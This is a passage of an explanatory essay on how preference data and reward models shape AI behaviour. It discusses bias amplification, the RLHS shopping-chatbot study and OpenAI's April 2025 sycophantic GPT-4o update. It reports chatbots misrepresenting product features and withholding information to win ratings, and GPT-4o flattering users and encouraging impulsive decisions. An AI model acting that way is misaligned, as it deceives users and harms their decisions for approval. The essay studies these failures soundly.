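The researchers then examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time.

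The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how a preference as weak as the one for jargon can grow. If two answers differ only in jargon and raters choose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, its score leads by ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. A system that always picked the higher-scoring answer would use jargon every time. In practice, developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(lead/β). If β is 0.1 and the model originally used jargon half the time, it ends up using it about 85% of the time, even though nearly half of the raters' verdicts went against jargon.

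The reward models did not enlarge every tilt in human choices. They favoured answers that agreed too much with the user about as often as people did, and for list formatting their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs. Raters in the original data may also have chosen answers with lists because those answers were better in other ways, and different people judged the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test confident tone, and none of their judges had a stake in the answers. Their study supports the claim that reward models can enlarge a tilt, whatever caused it.

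### Ratings before and after the consequences

The nearest direct evidence on living with an answer's consequences comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They argue that raters who judge an answer immediately have to predict its consequences, and that the answer itself can distort the prediction. For example, a shopping assistant can raise its rating by making a customer too optimistic about a purchase. They address this by showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

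Researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using an AI model in place of human raters. For the first version, the AI rater compared conversations without seeing their outcomes. For the second, it first saw whether the product the simulated customer bought had the required feature. In one test, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The first version recommended a $1,010 set and said it had 8K, although its resolution was unspecified. The second recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

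The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to each version. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. A decision's value was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

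| Chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good, but the ratings people gave after the outcome differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings also did not correlate significantly with how good their decisions were.

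These results are strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, but they don't show the effect of having a stake in the outcome. Every participant received $1.10, and nobody bought or returned anything. Hindsight gave participants information, but it also made the expected response fairly obvious, since the researchers told them that their television lacked the one feature they needed and then asked how satisfied they were.

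People who have to live with an answer have a reason to take care before they choose, because they could lose something, and they later learn from experience whether they chose well. Liang and colleagues tested the benefit of that experience. They did not measure the effect of a possible loss, because participants could ask only the chatbot, while a real buyer might have looked up the television on the manufacturer's website.

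No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people who rate AI outputs either to live with the answer they choose or only to judge it. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) randomly assigned workers to differently worded descriptions of a 10-cent bonus, but those workers were labelling the emotions in tweets. The idea that raters undervalue accuracy because mistakes don't affect them is therefore still an inference from experiments on other choices.

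The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people pairs of answers, one confident but wrong and the other hesitant but right, on a task such as planning a route or filling in a form. Half the participants would carry out the task using the answer they chose and earn money if it worked. The other half would only choose. If 60% of those who only choose pick the right answer, detecting a rise to 70% in the other group would take about 350 people in each group. The experiment should also include pairs that differ only in tone, since having something at stake might make people more cautious about everything.

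### Users who have a stake and still reward flattery

Developers already get feedback from people who live with the answers, because users of AI products can rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This feedback can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

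OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

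The case does not isolate the effect of users' ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how it handled recent information. It called its explanation an early assessment. The expert testers worried more about tone and style, and did not explicitly identify flattery as a problem. But OpenAI does say that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

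Users have a stake in the advice, but usually rate it before they follow it. Someone who asks whether to quit his job can approve of an encouraging answer within seconds and discover months later that it was bad advice. He also gives up nothing by clicking the button, and his click doesn't change the answer he received. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

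A larger set of real ratings shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was lower when there were signs that such a distortion had taken place. This looks like the fall in ratings after the outcome in the shopping experiment, but the researchers identified these conversations by signs that often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were partly to be expected.

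Giving raters a stake would therefore not be enough if they still had to judge immediately. The shopping participants, who had no stake, approved of bad advice, and ChatGPT's users apparently did too, even though they had a stake. Both groups rated the advice before they could know how it would turn out.

### What the survey remedies would cost

Some of the remedies that economists use in surveys could improve preference data, though each was designed for a somewhat different problem.

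The cheapest option is to tell raters how the developer will use their verdicts. Coyne suggests making the consequence plain in the question itself, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all. This suits raters who exercise authority. But one verdict among 100,000 has little influence, and a rater who never uses the product may not care what it does. Raters who do care gain a reason to misreport their preferences. A developer that plans to overrule raters also cannot honestly tell them that their verdicts will count. Nobody yet knows how much such wording changes raters' verdicts, and Coyne calls for experiments to find out.

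Asking raters how certain they are adds one click per comparison, but discarding the unsure verdicts could increase a bias in the results. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the confident, wrong answer about the coat, and 40 choose the hesitant, right one. If the confident answer also makes raters surer of their choice, 45 of the 60 might say they are certain, compared with 20 of the 40. Keeping only the certain verdicts would raise the wrong answer's share from 60% to 69%, and the developer would lose 35 verdicts it had paid for.

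Confidence is more useful when someone has checked that it goes with accuracy. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was right 87.7% of the time, and less often when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences it was least sure about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of human raters. Using people for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Raters don't have to care more about accuracy in every comparison under this arrangement, because they check facts only where they help most. It works only for claims that somebody can verify, and the researchers needed reliable labels to learn when to trust the AI.

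Having raters act on the answers they choose comes closest to the real sale of a mug. A rater could cook the recipe or follow the instructions for repairing a bicycle. At $18 an hour, a two-minute comparison costs 60 cents. If she then spends half an hour following the answer she chose, the cost rises to $9.60, so $10,000 buys about 1,000 comparisons instead of nearly 17,000. Making her act on one choice in 20, picked at random, would cut the average to $1.05 and allow about 9,500 comparisons. But experiments disagree about whether a small chance of real consequences affects people as much as the certainty of them. The method is also unsuitable for many kinds of advice, because no developer should ask raters to try a doubtful dose of medicine or leave their jobs.

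The developer could instead collect delayed ratings from users who have lived with the output, by asking them a week later whether the advice worked. Many would not reply, and those who did might be unusually pleased or angry. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, so the developer would need many ratings to judge it fairly.

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, and the simulation need not be perfect. In one of Liang and colleagues' training runs, the average value of customers' decisions was −0.71 with immediate ratings and 0.18 when a large AI model simulated the outcomes. When the small model in training simulated its own outcomes, the value was still 0.12. But raters can penalize only the faults that the simulation reveals. Customers learned only about the product they had bought, so one chatbot withheld information about other products. A customer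 who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks bought one for $950, although a $770 dishwasher also had them.

Repeating items is an easy way to check whether raters are stable. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring raters by their consistency with themselves, because comparing them with experts works badly when people have different preferences. This is a sensible check for guessing, but a rater whose pay depends on consistency can do very well by always choosing the longer or more confident answer, so the check could reward the habit that worries developers.

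Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend changing the order of the answers, and they note that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the results of opinion surveys. Such an option would separate raters who have no preference from those who have a weak one, though tired raters could also use it to avoid choosing. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, none of these checks would reveal the difference.

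A developer who knows about a particular bias in raters' choices can also correct for it after collecting them. Bharadwaj and colleagues added artificial comparisons in which the version with more jargon, length or flattery always lost. After further training on these, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The method is inexpensive, but the developer must know what raters overvalue and by how much. Like dividing survey answers by two, it will overcorrect wherever the feature makes an answer better.

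### When a detached judge is fairer

All these remedies are meant to bring the rater's judgment closer to the user's, but the user's judgment can be the wrong one when an answer affects somebody else. Suppose a man asks an AI model to help him write an advertisement for his car that hides a fault in the gearbox. In one answer, the model writes the advertisement, and he sells the car for $800 more than it is worth. In the other, the model declines and suggests how to describe the fault honestly. He has a real stake in the result, and he prefers the first answer both before and after the sale. The buyer, who has to pay $1,500 for repairs, never sees the conversation and can't rate it.

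A paid rater gains nothing from the sale and can consider both people. Hypothetical choices may even help here. In the dictator games, people gave away more of an imaginary £5 than of a real one. A developer who wants a model to treat third parties fairly may prefer the more generous answer, even though it predicts poorly what people do with real money.

Detachment doesn't guarantee fairness, though. A rater also loses nothing when a model refuses a reasonable request, so she might approve of too many refusals, although the crowd raters Hosking and colleagues studied marked refusals down more than anything else. A detached rater may also miss a harm. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that what people know depends partly on their social position, to argue that the people a decision could hurt are often the only ones who can foresee how. If so, a developer would want raters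 from the groups at risk to judge questions of harm, even though they are not detached.

These considerations suggest using different judges for different questions. Users who have followed a piece of advice can report whether it worked, fact-checkers can establish whether it was true, and people who don't profit from it can judge its effects on others. Coyne recommends collecting judgments about such qualities separately, with raters and instructions suited to each. That costs more than asking one person which of two answers is better. The developer must also decide how much the seller's satisfaction should count against the buyer's loss, and Coyne leaves open whether designers, experts or the public should settle such conflicts.
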